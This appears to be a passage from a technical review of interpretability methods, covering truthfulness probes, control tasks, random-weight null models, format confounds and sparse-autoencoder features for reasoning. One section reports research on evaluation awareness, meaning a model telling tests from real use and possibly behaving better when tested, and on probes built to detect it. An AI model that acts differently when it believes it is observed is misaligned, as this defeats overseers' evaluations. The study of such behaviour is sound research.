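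This baseline matters more when a probe is tested on a new dataset. Orgad and colleagues scored each probe by the larger of its AUC and one minus its AUC, so no score could fall below 0.5. Most of the probes they trained on one dataset scored above 0.5 on others, but under this scoring rule that is weak evidence of a general signal for truth. After they subtracted the logit baseline's score, little transfer remained except between tasks that require similar skills, such as recalling facts. They concluded that models encode several kinds of truthfulness rather than a universal one.

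Orgad and colleagues also used a probe to choose among 30 sampled answers to the same question. For some kinds of error, this raised Mistral's accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points over using the model's default answer, choosing at random or taking a majority vote. They took this as a sign that a model can encode the right answer and still give a wrong one. They did not compare the probe with choosing by logits, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain the model's own output scores could have provided.

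### What the truthfulness signal consists of

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, object to the widespread assumption that the last token carries the signal. In "Boston is in the US." the last token is the full stop, and the model may not have carried the relevant information that far. Their probe takes all the tokens of a statement as input. Training first finds the tokens that best distinguish one class of statements, such as true ones, from the rest. It then keeps the high-scoring tokens from the part that determines whether the statement is true, such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia", and trains a final linear classifier on them.

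One study tested 16 open models on true statements, false statements and a third class of statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". Difference-of-means probes at the last token often confidently classed the invented statements as true or false. They did even worse when applied to every token, with the highest-scoring class as the verdict, though this is a harsh test because they weren't trained on mid-sentence tokens. Much of the whole-sentence probe's improvement over them also seems to come from the third class rather than the token positions used. A three-class linear probe trained only on the last token performed about as well there as the whole-sentence probe, although it transferred less well to other datasets.

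A signal that a probe finds at the answer tokens could come from the question or from the answer alone. In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) distinguished these sources in 12 models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters. They blocked attention from the key words of the question to all later positions, then called a case question-anchored if the probe's prediction changed and answer-anchored if it did not.

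Splitting cases by whether the blocking flips the verdict guarantees that the two groups react differently to the blocking, so that difference is not evidence for two mechanisms. Two other results are better evidence. Before making the split, Luo and colleagues measured how strongly the probe's verdict depended on attention to the question and found two separate peaks, one near zero. When they removed the question and ran the model on its answer alone, verdicts in the answer-anchored group barely changed. In those cases the probe must be relying on something in the answer, perhaps because some answers are usually wrong regardless of the question.

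The question-anchored cases involved better-known subjects, and the models answered them more accurately. Training separate probes for the two groups, or adjusting attention to the question according to the group, improved detection. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the second method raised the AUC for Llama-3-8B from 0.70 to 0.79. These experiments intervene on the model but measure the probe's output, so they show where the probe's information comes from but not whether the model uses it to write the answer.

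Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that such probes mainly detect whether the model is recalling stored associations, which may be wrong. For example, "Barack Obama" and "Chicago" often appear together in training text, so a model may name Chicago as his birthplace, although he was born in Honolulu. On their account, such an error comes from the same kind of recall as a correct answer. They tested Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on 12,293 factual prompts. To classify the errors, they blocked attention from the subject's name and measured how much the output changed. They called an error "associated" if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and "unassociated" otherwise.

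For Llama, a probe on the last token distinguished unassociated errors from correct answers with an AUC of 0.93, but the AUC for associated errors was only 0.69. For Mistral, the figures were 0.92 and 0.63. Part of the contrast is circular, as Cheang and colleagues acknowledge for their attention results, because the labels already reflect how much the model drew on the subject. A simpler baseline that doesn't use the model's activations supports their case. Monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page gave an AUC of 0.87 for unassociated errors and 0.48 for associated ones. A probe tested on many obscure subjects can therefore seem to detect falsehoods when it is mostly responding to how familiar the subject is. Detection is weakest on well-known subjects, where associated errors are most common.

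### Controls on the probe and the data

Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks to find out how much of a probe's success is due to the probe's own capacity to learn. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) sets out the recipe for parts of speech. Each word in the vocabulary gets a random label, so that "walk" might become an adjective, and every occurrence of the word keeps that label. A researcher then trains the same kind of probe on the random labels and calculates its selectivity:

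$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

A probe that learns the real task and a control task with random labels equally well may simply have memorised a label for each word. Hewitt and Liang found that, for parts of speech, linear probes were more selective than small neural networks: they had similar accuracy on the real task but lower accuracy on the control. The control is only informative if the same words occur in training and testing. If a study of atomic numbers tests a probe on elements it has never seen, memorised random labels are useless, so the control score falls to chance even if the probe has memorised them.

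The method assumes that activations contain nothing that helps with random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) challenges this assumption. Its probe gets labels by prompting the language model instead of training a separate classifier. It scored 74.48% on a part-of-speech control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, it was the least selective probe in the comparison, although other tests in the same paper suggested the opposite. Activations that clearly identify words make any word-by-word labelling easier to learn, so a high control score can reflect the activations as well as the probe.

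A probe trained on activations from several positions may succeed by detecting position alone. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict which activations from a chain of thought will work when patched into another run. Patches from early positions succeed more often, so recognising early positions helps a probe predict success. One control gives all activations from the same position a single random label, which a probe can learn only by detecting the position. Another shuffles the real labels among the activations at each position. The real probes' AUC exceeded that of the second control by 0.284 on average for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so the real probes also detected differences between activations at the same position.

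Shuffling labels across the whole dataset is a weaker control. It measures how well a probe can do through overfitting or because some labels are more common than others, but it cannot expose a confound, because the shuffle also breaks the confound's link with the labels. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), which tests what models encode about geography, averages the results of ten such shuffles. For numerical variables, it reports the share of the control's error that the real probe eliminates.

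Voita and Titov (2020) replaced accuracy with description length, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. The sender transmits the labels in blocks. After each block, both sides train the same probe on all the labels so far, and its predictions make the next block cheaper to send. With $K$ possible labels, and blocks ending at examples $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_S$, the total is

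$$L = t_1 \log_2 K \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid h_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big),$$

where $\theta_i$ is the probe trained on the first $t_i$ examples. Two probes may end up with the same accuracy, one after a hundred examples and the other after ten thousand, and the first gives a much shorter code. The measure thus penalises memorisation. It gives no protection against a confound that is easy to decode, which would make the code shorter still.

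To check for confounds in the wording, researchers can predict the labels from the text alone, as Garg did with counts of short strings. A probe that clearly beats this baseline has found something that such counts miss. If the two tie, researchers cannot tell whether the probe found anything more. None of these controls tests whether the model uses the information to produce its output. To test that, researchers have to remove the information and observe the output, as in amnesic probing.

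### The dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran a standard analysis. The analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. Méloux and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that research on neural networks produces similar results, with probes, sparse autoencoders and even some causal methods returning plausible explanations for networks with random weights.

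They propose to treat a random network as a null hypothesis. A researcher runs the whole analysis on the trained model, repeats it on $B$ copies with random weights, and calculates

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1},$$

where $T_{\text{obs}}$ is the trained model's score and $T_b$ the score of random copy $b$. Twenty copies are enough to reach significance at the 5% level, since the smallest possible value is then 1/21.

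Méloux and colleagues used 1,000 film reviews to compare sentiment probes on trained BERT with probes on 100 copies that had random weights. The probes did much better than chance at every layer of the trained model, but the statistical test could not distinguish the trained model from the random copies at any layer. A random network still gives different words different activations, so a probe on their average can learn that "terrible" tends to appear in negative reviews. Probes for parts of speech scored significantly higher on the trained model than on the random copies only in the middle layers.

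A third test, on the small model Pythia-160M, probed for the latitude and longitude of places. The word embeddings alone gave an $R^2$ of about 0.45. Passing them through random layers lowered this to about 0.38. Trained layers kept it somewhat higher than random layers did, and the difference was clearly significant by the last layers. Most of the probe's improvement over guessing came from location information already present in the embeddings.

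A layer can fail this test and still contain the information. Méloux and colleagues make this point about part-of-speech information, much of which a linear probe can find in the embeddings and still recover after random layers. The comparison isolates how much training has added to the layers. Other null models are useful for other questions. For instance, randomising a single block of layers tests whether that block matters, and partly trained snapshots show when a result first appears.

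Comparisons with random networks also can't show whether a trained model computes the labeled variable or something that varies with it. Méloux and colleagues see a deeper problem, called non-identifiability in statistics, in which several incompatible explanations fit the data equally well. More data of the same kind does not help to choose between them. For probes, they recommend deciding in advance to allow fewer explanations, for example by limiting the probe's complexity. They add that researchers should report all the explanations that remain rather than pick one arbitrarily.

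### When labels follow the format

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, tested whether a probe that seems to detect the type of reasoning is detecting the task's format instead. They gave Qwen3-14B, an open model with 40 layers, 250 questions from each of three benchmarks, one each for deduction, induction and abduction (inferring the best explanation). At layer 32, a linear probe on the last token of the prompt identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy. They then used regression to predict the activations from the benchmark's identity, the number of answer options and the length of the response, and subtracted the prediction. Accuracy on what remained was about 33.5%, against 33.3% for guessing. They concluded that the separation between reasoning types had been due entirely to format.

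That conclusion does not follow, because the benchmark was identical with the label. Every deduction question came from one source, every induction question from another and every abduction question from the third. Subtracting what the benchmark predicts makes the average residual $r_i$ zero within each class. The gradient of a logistic probe's loss for the weights of class $k$ is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_k} = \sum_i (p_{ik} - y_{ik})\, r_i ,$$

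where $p_{ik}$ is the predicted probability of class $k$ for example $i$, and $y_{ik}$ is 1 if that class is correct and 0 otherwise. With all weights at zero, every $p_{ik}$ is one third. The sum is then a third of all the residuals minus the residuals of class $k$, and both totals are zero. Training therefore has no reason to move the weights, and the probe can only guess. (The regression that Sahoo and colleagues used shrinks its estimates slightly, so the totals are nearly rather than exactly zero.)

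Accuracy would have fallen to chance even if Qwen3-14B had separate internal states for deduction and induction. Sahoo and colleagues partly concede this, noting that the step may remove genuine signal. They leave a test that subtracts only option count and response length for future work.

The reported accuracy of 33.3% for a probe that receives only the number of options also looks wrong. One benchmark has two options per question and the others have four, so such a probe could identify the first benchmark every time and guess between the other two, for an accuracy of about 67%. The design does support a narrower conclusion, which is that when each type of reasoning comes from its own benchmark, a perfect probe score can't show whether the probe detects the type of reasoning or the benchmark. Distinguishing the two would require questions of all three types in the same format and from the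 same source.

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) came closer to such a design. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to distinguish tests from real use, which matters because a model could behave better when tested. Earlier studies had trained probes to separate benchmark questions from ordinary chat messages, which also differ in layout. Devbunova varied layout separately from whether a prompt was a test. She had another model rewrite some user requests from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. For tests in a casual style, she used opening lines from MuTual, a dataset of dialogues for testing reasoning. The table gives the share of prompts that probes at layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct classified as tests.

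| Prompts | Probe trained on benchmarks and chats only | Probe trained on all four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Opening lines of test dialogues | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User requests in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual kind of probe responded almost entirely to the format. The other layers tested gave similar results. Rewriting user requests in formal academic prose, without the benchmark layout, had almost no effect, so the layout mattered rather than the tone.

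The second probe's success is harder to interpret because all the real-use prompts, rewritten or not, come from ShareGPT, and none of the tests do. Devbunova takes the success as a sign that a probe can learn the context once format is no longer correlated with it, but the probe may have learned to recognise what ShareGPT users typically ask about. The perfect score on the dialogue lines strengthens this suspicion, since the opening line of a conversation need not contain any sign that it belongs to a test. Trying the probe on real-use prompts from a different collection would help to distinguish the two explanations.

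### Predicting activations from features

Shen and colleagues turn the method around. A decoding probe predicts a property from an activation, whereas their encoding probe predicts the activation from a list of properties $f$:

$$\hat{h} = W f + b, \qquad \mathrm{UV} = \frac{\sum_i \lVert h_i - \hat{h}_i \rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert h_i - \bar{h} \rVert^2} = 1 - R^2 .$$

Unexplained variance (UV) is the share of the variation in the activations that the properties do not predict. To measure what one property contributes, Shen and colleagues remove it, refit the probe and see how much UV rises.

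The accuracies of decoding probes for different properties are not comparable. In the speech model wav2vec2, the best probes identified the speaker 94.5% of the time and the speech sound 70.3% of the time, but the two tasks differ in difficulty and in the number of possible answers. An encoding probe, which predicts activations from a list of properties, measures both on the same scale. It reversed the order, because removing speech sounds from the list raised the unexplained variance (UV) more than removing the speaker did.

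The contrast was sharpest in a version of wav2vec2 fine-tuned to recognise speakers. In its top layers, decoding probes could still identify speech sounds well above the baseline, but removing the sounds from the encoding probe's list barely changed UV. Removing the speaker left almost all the variation unexplained. Information can therefore be easy to decode even when it accounts for very little of the variation in activations.

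The second weakness concerns correlated properties. A probe for parts of speech may succeed because activations identify words and most words have one usual part of speech. In BERT, removing the syntactic properties from the list raised UV even though information about the words remained, so Shen and colleagues conclude that the activations contain syntax beyond what the words explain. But they represented the words with fastText vectors and used a linear fit, so some of what they credit to syntax could be information about words that those vectors do not capture linearly. Listing every word separately would avoid that problem, but any property that the word fully determines, such as an element's atomic number, would then appear to contribute nothing.

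A property's contribution also depends on how many numbers describe it, so Shen and colleagues advise caution in ranking properties. The encoding probe is as observational as the decoding probe, so a large share of the variance does not imply that later layers use the information. A property that explains little of the variance could still determine the model's answer.

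## Matching sparse-autoencoder features to reasoning text

Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained without labels, so researchers have to find the few features related to reasoning among tens of thousands. They can't inspect them all, so they rank the features by a score and examine the highest-ranked ones, and the choice of score strongly affects what they find.

### Activity near a list of words

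In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a version of Llama-3.1-8B further trained on reasoning from the larger model DeepSeek-R1. They trained an SAE with 65,536 features on the output of layer 19, using a billion tokens, half from ordinary chats and half from reasoning about maths, science, code and puzzles. About 85 features were active at a time, and together they explained 84.2% of the variance in the activations.

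To find words that mark reasoning, the researchers compared DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces with reference solutions to the same problems. They ranked words by how much more often they occurred in the traces, dropped those common in books, and chose ten of the rest. They were looking for words like "perhaps", "however" and "alternatively". The reference solutions also proceed step by step, so this comparison picks out the language of thinking aloud rather than deduction.

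Let $R$ be the word list, $D_R$ the activations from two tokens before each listed word to three tokens after it, and $D_{\neg R}$ all other activations from the traces. With $\mu(i,D)$ for the average strength of feature $i$ on $D$, the score is

$$\mathrm{ReasonScore}_i = \frac{\mu(i,D_R)}{\sum_j \mu(j,D_R)}\,H_i^{\alpha} - \frac{\mu(i,D_{\neg R})}{\sum_j \mu(j,D_{\neg R})}, \qquad H_i = -\frac{1}{\log |R|}\sum_{r \in R} p_i(r)\log p_i(r).$$

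Each fraction is the feature's share of all feature activity in that part of the text, and $p_i(r)$ is the share of the feature's activity near listed words that falls near the word $r$. The entropy term $H_i$ is 0 for a feature that fires near only one listed word and 1 for a feature equally active near all ten. A feature that fires only near "wait" therefore cannot score above zero. Galichin and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.7, so a feature that fires equally near two of the words keeps 43% of the first fraction. The penalty removes detectors of single words but not a detector of hesitant words in general. A feature that is steadily active throughout the reasoning scores about zero at best, because the contrast text comes from the same traces.

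Galichin and colleagues kept the top 0.3% of features, or 200. This cut-off would return 200 features even if none were related to reasoning. They then read the passages that activate each feature and checked which output tokens it promotes. They judged that 46 of the 200 matched uncertainty (such as feature 61104), exploration of alternatives (25953) or reflection on earlier steps (4395). The patterns of the rest were too ambiguous to classify.

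### Steering with the selected features

Next, they amplified each of the 46 features by adding its decoder direction at twice the feature's maximum strength. On MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, 9 features raised accuracy by at least half a point, 29 had little effect or lowered it by up to two points, and 8 lowered it by up to four. They tested the nine best further, along with feature 3942, which shortened the traces. The table gives some of the results. Accuracy is based on a majority vote over four answers, and length is in thousands of tokens.

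| Amplified feature | MATH-500 accuracy | MATH-500 length | AIME 2024 accuracy | AIME 2024 length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.2% | 3.9 | 53.3% | 12.4 |
| 4395 | 95.4% | 4.1 | 56.7% | 14.7 |
| 16778 | 94.0% | 4.7 | 56.7% | 14.1 |
| 61104 | 95.0% | 3.6 | 66.7% | 12.0 |
| 3942 | 93.0% | 3.4 | 56.7% | 11.1 |

Galichin and colleagues summarise their results as a 2.2% gain in performance with 20.5% longer traces, but these two MATH-500 figures come from different features. Feature 4395 produced the gain and lengthened traces by only about 5%, while feature 16778 produced the longest traces and a gain of 0.8 points. The largest improvement was on AIME 2024, a maths competition with 30 problems, where feature 61104 raised the number solved by four and slightly shortened the traces. Longer reasoning therefore can't explain all the gains. The MATH-500 figures are probably also somewhat inflated,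 because Galichin and colleagues used the same benchmark to choose the nine features.

They also examined when the 46 features appear. They trained an SAE on the original Llama-3.1-8B with general text, then continued its training on the reasoning model, on reasoning text, or on both. They counted a feature as present if the SAE at that stage had one pointing in a similar direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7). None of the 46 was present at the start or after switching only the model, and 4% were present after switching only the text. After both switches, 60% or 51% were present, depending on the order. The 4% is some evidence that the features don't respond only to words, since the original model was reading the same hesitant words. But as Galichin and colleagues acknowledge, reasoning training might only have rotated the direction for a word enough to bring the similarity below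 the threshold.

### Differences between texts

Other researchers compare whole passages. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, took 1,000 texts from each of two reasoning collections and 1,000 from the Pile, a large collection of general text, and cut them to chunks of 64 tokens. For each chunk $x$ they recorded a feature's highest activation, $a_i(x) = \max_t z_{i,t}$, and ranked the features by Cohen's d, the difference in means divided by the pooled standard deviation:

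$$d_i = \frac{\bar a_i^{\text{reasoning}} - \bar a_i^{\text{other}}}{s_i}.$$

The top 100 features had an average $d$ between 0.68 and 1.04, depending on the model, layer and collection, which is medium to large by the usual conventions. For the SAE that Galichin and colleagues trained, the averages were 0.68 and 0.78. Ma and colleagues treated the features only as candidates to test by inserting typical words into other text.

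Cohen's d favours features that fire often. Suppose a feature fires at a fixed strength in a share $p$ of reasoning chunks and never in other text. With equal numbers of chunks,

$$d = \sqrt{\frac{2p}{1-p}} .$$

A feature that fires in half of the reasoning chunks scores 1.41, while one that fires in 5% of them scores 0.32, even though both fire only on reasoning text. A feature that tracks a common stylistic habit will therefore outrank one that tracks a rare event, such as abandoning an approach.

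Taking the maximum over positions preserves brief spikes, but longer texts are more likely to contain a spike by chance. A feature that fires at random on one token in a thousand will fire at least once in 6% of 64-token chunks and in 98% of 4,000-token traces. Using chunks of equal length avoids this problem. Averaging over positions also avoids it, but dilutes features that fire only once or twice. In *CorrSteer*, Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2025) compared the two methods for choosing features to amplify in Gemma-2-2B. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the model normally refused 45% of the time. Amplifying the features chosen with the maximum raised this to 68%, while amplifying those chosen with the average lowered it to zero.

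The contrast text matters at least as much. One of the two reasoning collections consists of maths problems, so comparing it with the Pile will also pick out features for algebra. Galichin and colleagues avoided this by comparing tokens within the same traces, but their score then depends entirely on which ten words they chose.

### Correlation with correct answers

Cho and colleagues did without a reasoning corpus. They recorded each feature's activity $z_i$ while the model wrote its answer, scored the answer as right or wrong ($y$), and computed the correlation

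$$r_i = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(z_i, y)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(z_i)\,\mathrm{Var}(y)}} .$$

This score favours anything that accompanies correct answers, including signs that a question is easy. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the features it selected in 11 of 25 layers concerned formatting, such as colons, semicolons and code syntax. Amplifying the features from the other 14 layers still gave most of the improvement in accuracy. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that require multi-step reasoning, amplifying the top feature from every layer lowered average accuracy from 54% to 40%, with large differences between runs. Cho and colleagues suggest that different steps of a solution need different adjustments.

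The same score can be used without the reasoning model's activations. In *What Makes Good Multilingual Reasoning?*, Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2026) used LaBSE, a separate model that turns text into vectors, to embed reasoning traces, and trained SAEs on the embeddings. They kept the 20 features whose activity correlated most strongly with accuracy. These features describe the text of successful reasoning, not the internal states of the model that wrote it. A correlation between correctness and a feature of the model's own activations may also reflect only the text.

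### Attribution to the word "wait"

Reasoning models often write "wait" before they check or abandon a step. Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, looked for features that make the word more or less likely. They trained a crosscoder, a variant of the SAE that learns one dictionary for two models, on the reasoning model that Galichin and colleagues used and its base model. The crosscoder had 32,768 features and read the residual stream after layer 15.

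Their target $M(x)$ is the model's total probability for "wait" in its various spellings as the next token. A feature's contribution is the drop in $M$ when the feature is set to zero. Measuring this directly would take 32,768 extra runs per text, so they estimated it for all features at once from a gradient:

$$m_i(x) = M(x) - M(x \mid z_i \leftarrow 0) \;\approx\; z_i(x)\; w_i \cdot \nabla_h M(x),$$

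where $w_i$ is the feature's decoder direction. They averaged the estimates over 620 traces cut off just before the first "wait", and kept the 50 features that raised the probability most and the 50 that lowered it most.

This score, unlike the others, estimates the effect of an intervention, though only on the choice of one word. Features that raised the word's probability mostly fired on "wait" and "But", and amplifying them often made the model repeat "wait" endlessly. Features that lowered it were more varied: one fired on the full stop at the end of a line of reasoning and another on final answers, while amplifying others made the model start again or express uncertainty. Troitskii and colleagues found what each feature fires on by searching a large collection of text, but the steering results come from one problem about three primes that add up to 100.

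Troitskii and colleagues also tested four features on 100 problems from MATH-500, amplifying each over the first 100 tokens. Accuracy was 84%, 81% and 79% for three features that lower the probability of "wait", close to the baseline of 81%, but it fell to 61% for a feature that raises it. Median trace length increased for all four features, by 21% to 45%, which suggests that a feature's effect on the probability of "wait" poorly predicts its effect on how long the model reasons.

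Attribution and correlation can rank features very differently. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) compared them on four pairs of models and SAEs. They removed single features and checked whether the correct answer became more or less likely. Among removals that had an effect, gradients predicted the direction in 91–97% of cases and linear probes in 17–35%. The probes probably did worse than chance because they read only the final position, so they predict no change when a feature fires only earlier. In an example the researchers chose afterwards to illustrate this difference in rankings, Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature ranked first by association barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while removing the 23rd-ranked feature raised it from 0.35 to 0.40.

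### Sentences as the unit

A word such as "but" can open an objection or merely join two clauses, so Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analysed sentence-length steps rather than single words in *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them*. They collected a small reasoning model's solutions to 500 maths problems, using DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, split the reasoning at the delimiter between steps, and trained an SAE with 2,048 features on the activations at the delimiters. They then had GPT-5 label each step as reflection, backtracking or other, and noted which features were most active for each label.

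Features for reflection and backtracking lay close together in the dictionary and overlapped, while those for other steps were scattered. The behaviours were generally more clearly separated in later layers. On AIME 2025, steering along the average reflection direction reduced the number of reflection steps from 90.5 to 58.6 with the strongest suppression and raised it to 166.9 with the strongest amplification.

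The choice of layer limits what this shows about whole sentences. The steering changed the final layer at the last token of each step, and nothing added there passes directly to later positions. It can therefore affect later text only through the choice of the next token, which opens the next step. In a separate experiment with features linked to confidence, "Wait" and "Alternatively" became rarer at the start of steps and numbers became more common, which fits this account.

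*Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (2026) also uses steps as the unit, but gives the SAE the preceding context separately so that the features capture what each step adds. Probes on these features predicted each step's correctness, coherence and length. Length could confound the correctness result if longer steps contain more mistakes.

### Searching 65,536 features at once

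Suppose that none of the 65,536 features has any connection with reasoning, and a researcher tests each of them at $p < 0.01$. About

$$65{,}536 \times 0.01 \approx 655$$

will pass by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives $0.01/65{,}536 \approx 1.5 \times 10^{-7}$. At that threshold, the probability of even one false hit is at most 1%.

A less strict approach controls the expected share of false discoveries. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) does this with "knockoffs", synthetic copies of features that preserve their correlations with one another but have no link of their own to the labels. A feature counts as a discovery only if a classifier gives it clearly more weight than its copy. With a target of at most 10% false discoveries, the test linked 129 of the 512 most active features in an SAE for Pythia-70M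 to sentiment in film reviews. Enkhbayar concludes that the other 75% are noise or spurious, but a feature can also fail because the test is too weak to detect its contribution.

Confounds are harder to rule out than chance correlations. A feature that detects the word "wait" fires more often in reasoning text because the word occurs more often there. For $n$ chunks of each kind, the test statistic for Cohen's d is about $d\sqrt{n/2}$, and the Bonferroni threshold is about 5.25. With 1,000 chunks of each kind, any feature with a $d$ above 0.23 passes. A word detector with a $d$ of 0.8 would reach 18, or 57 with 10,000 chunks of each kind. More data makes a confound more significant, and a stricter threshold can't distinguish it from a feature that tracks reasoning. Knockoffs don't help either, because they test whether an association exists, not what explains it. To separate the word from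 the reasoning, researchers need text that contains one without the other.

### SAE features as predictors

If SAE features correspond to the concepts a model works with, they should make good inputs for a classifier, at least when labelled examples are scarce. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 binary classification datasets, mainly with Gemma-2-9B. They selected the 16 or 128 features whose mean activation at the last token differed most between the classes, and trained a logistic probe on them. They compared this probe with five standard methods that used the raw activations.

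An SAE code cannot contain more information than the activation it is computed from, but it might make the relevant information easier to find. To test this, Kantamneni and colleagues used validation data to choose the best method for each dataset, once with SAE probes among the options and once without. With plenty of balanced data, they chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and including SAE probes slightly lowered average test performance. SAE probes brought no consistent gain with few examples or unbalanced classes. They also did worse than logistic regression on raw activations when labels were wrong or the test data differed from the training data.

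A weak baseline can make SAE probes look better than they are. SAE probes that used only the last token beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. When the SAE probes took each feature's maximum over all tokens and the baselines still used only the last token, the figure rose to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% once the baselines included an attention-pooled probe. Gallifant and colleagues had reported better results for SAE features, but their baseline used last-token activations. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) cautions that pooling alone doesn't explain the disagreement, because the studies also differed in their features and classifiers.

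Later work broadly agrees with the negative result. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026), probes on SAE codes and on raw activations both averaged 92.21 across eight datasets. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) used artificial activations built from known features, so the target concepts were known to exist. Ordinary probes detected these features with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.974, compared with about 0.88 for the best SAE. These comparisons measure prediction, so an SAE could still help discover a variable that nobody had thought to label.

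Readable features can also expose a flawed dataset. In the data that Kantamneni and colleagues used to distinguish AI-written from human text, a single feature reached an AUC of 0.82, but it fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space. They found the same flaw with an ordinary probe, which also responded most strongly to punctuation when they ran it on 2.8 million tokens of other text.

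## Testing whether the matched features track reasoning

Ma and colleagues used two tests to check whether their candidate features respond to reasoning or only to the words that accompany it. They inserted such words into ordinary passages, and they had a language model write counterexamples for individual features. None of the features they examined in full tracked reasoning itself.

They call something a genuine reasoning feature only if it meets three criteria:

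- **Reasoning specificity.** The feature fires reliably on text that involves reasoning, and much less on other text.
- **Non-spurious correlation.** It does not fire on other text merely because that text contains phrases like "therefore" or "let us consider".
- **Semantic invariance.** It keeps firing when someone rewrites the reasoning in a different style without changing the logic.

A high Cohen's d is evidence only of specificity, so Ma and colleagues tested the 100 features with the highest scores against the other two criteria. They ran these tests in 22 configurations, each a combination of model, layer, reasoning dataset and ranking method. The 14 main configurations cover two Gemma-3 models at three layers each, plus the reasoning model and SAE that Galichin and colleagues used. The other eight add three more models and two other ways of ranking features.

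### Inserting words into ordinary text

For each candidate feature, Ma and colleagues found the tokens on which it fires most strongly in reasoning text. They inserted a few of these tokens, usually three, into 500 ordinary passages of 64 tokens and compared the feature's highest activation in the altered passages with its highest activation in the unaltered ones. They tried eight kinds of insertion, such as putting the tokens at the start, scattering them, or adding whole two-token phrases, and classified each feature by the kind that had the largest effect. The table gives some results for candidates chosen with the maths collection.

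| Model and layer | Large effect (d ≥ 0.8) | Medium (0.5–0.8) | Small (0.2–0.5) | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B, layer 22 | 23% | 6% | 16% | 55% |
| Gemma-3-4B, layer 22 | 63% | 9% | 18% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, layer 19 | 46% | 12% | 19% | 23% |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 13 | 2% | 18% | 36% | 44% |

Across the 14 main configurations, 45% to 90% of candidates responded to the inserted tokens, counting small effects. Large effects occurred in 23% to 66% of candidates, and in Gemma-2-2B almost all the effects were small or medium. The small effects are unlikely to be due to chance, even with eight attempts per feature. With 500 passages in each condition, the standard error of $d$ is about $\sqrt{2/500} \approx 0.06$, so a $d$ of 0.2 is more than three standard errors from zero.

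It is less clear how closely the inserted words reproduce the effect of real reasoning text. For Gemma-3-12B at layer 22, the average activation was 417 in ordinary passages, 550 after the insertions and 558 in reasoning text. Ma and colleagues describe the last two figures as parity, but a few features with very large activations dominate these averages. The medians are 26, 69 and 144, so by that measure the insertions closed only about a third of the gap. The inserted words also make a passage less fluent, and inserting arbitrary words as a control would show how much of the effect comes from that.

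With the SAE from Galichin and colleagues, 77% of candidate features responded when the reasoning text came from the maths collection, and 59% when it came from the more general collection. Ma and colleagues chose their candidates by a different score, so these results don't directly test the 46 features that Galichin and colleagues had linked to reasoning.

### Counterexamples written for each feature

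Features with a negligible response went on to a second test. If a configuration had more than 20 such features, Ma and colleagues tested a random sample of 20. They gave the language model Gemini 3 Pro each feature's top tokens and some reasoning passages that strongly activated the feature. Gemini generated a hypothesis about what the feature detects, then wrote five passages that fit the hypothesis but contain no reasoning, and five paraphrases of the reasoning passages that were meant to keep their content.

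If $A$ is the feature's highest activation on the original reasoning passages and $a(x)$ its highest activation on a new passage $x$, the thresholds are

$$\text{false positive: } a(x) > 0.5A, \qquad \text{false negative: } a(x) < 0.05A.$$

The procedure ran for up to ten rounds and stopped early once it had three valid examples of each kind. Gemini then judged each feature using all the evidence. It classified none of the 248 features from the main configurations as genuine, with high confidence in 236 cases. It also found no genuine features in 126 further examinations across the other eight configurations.

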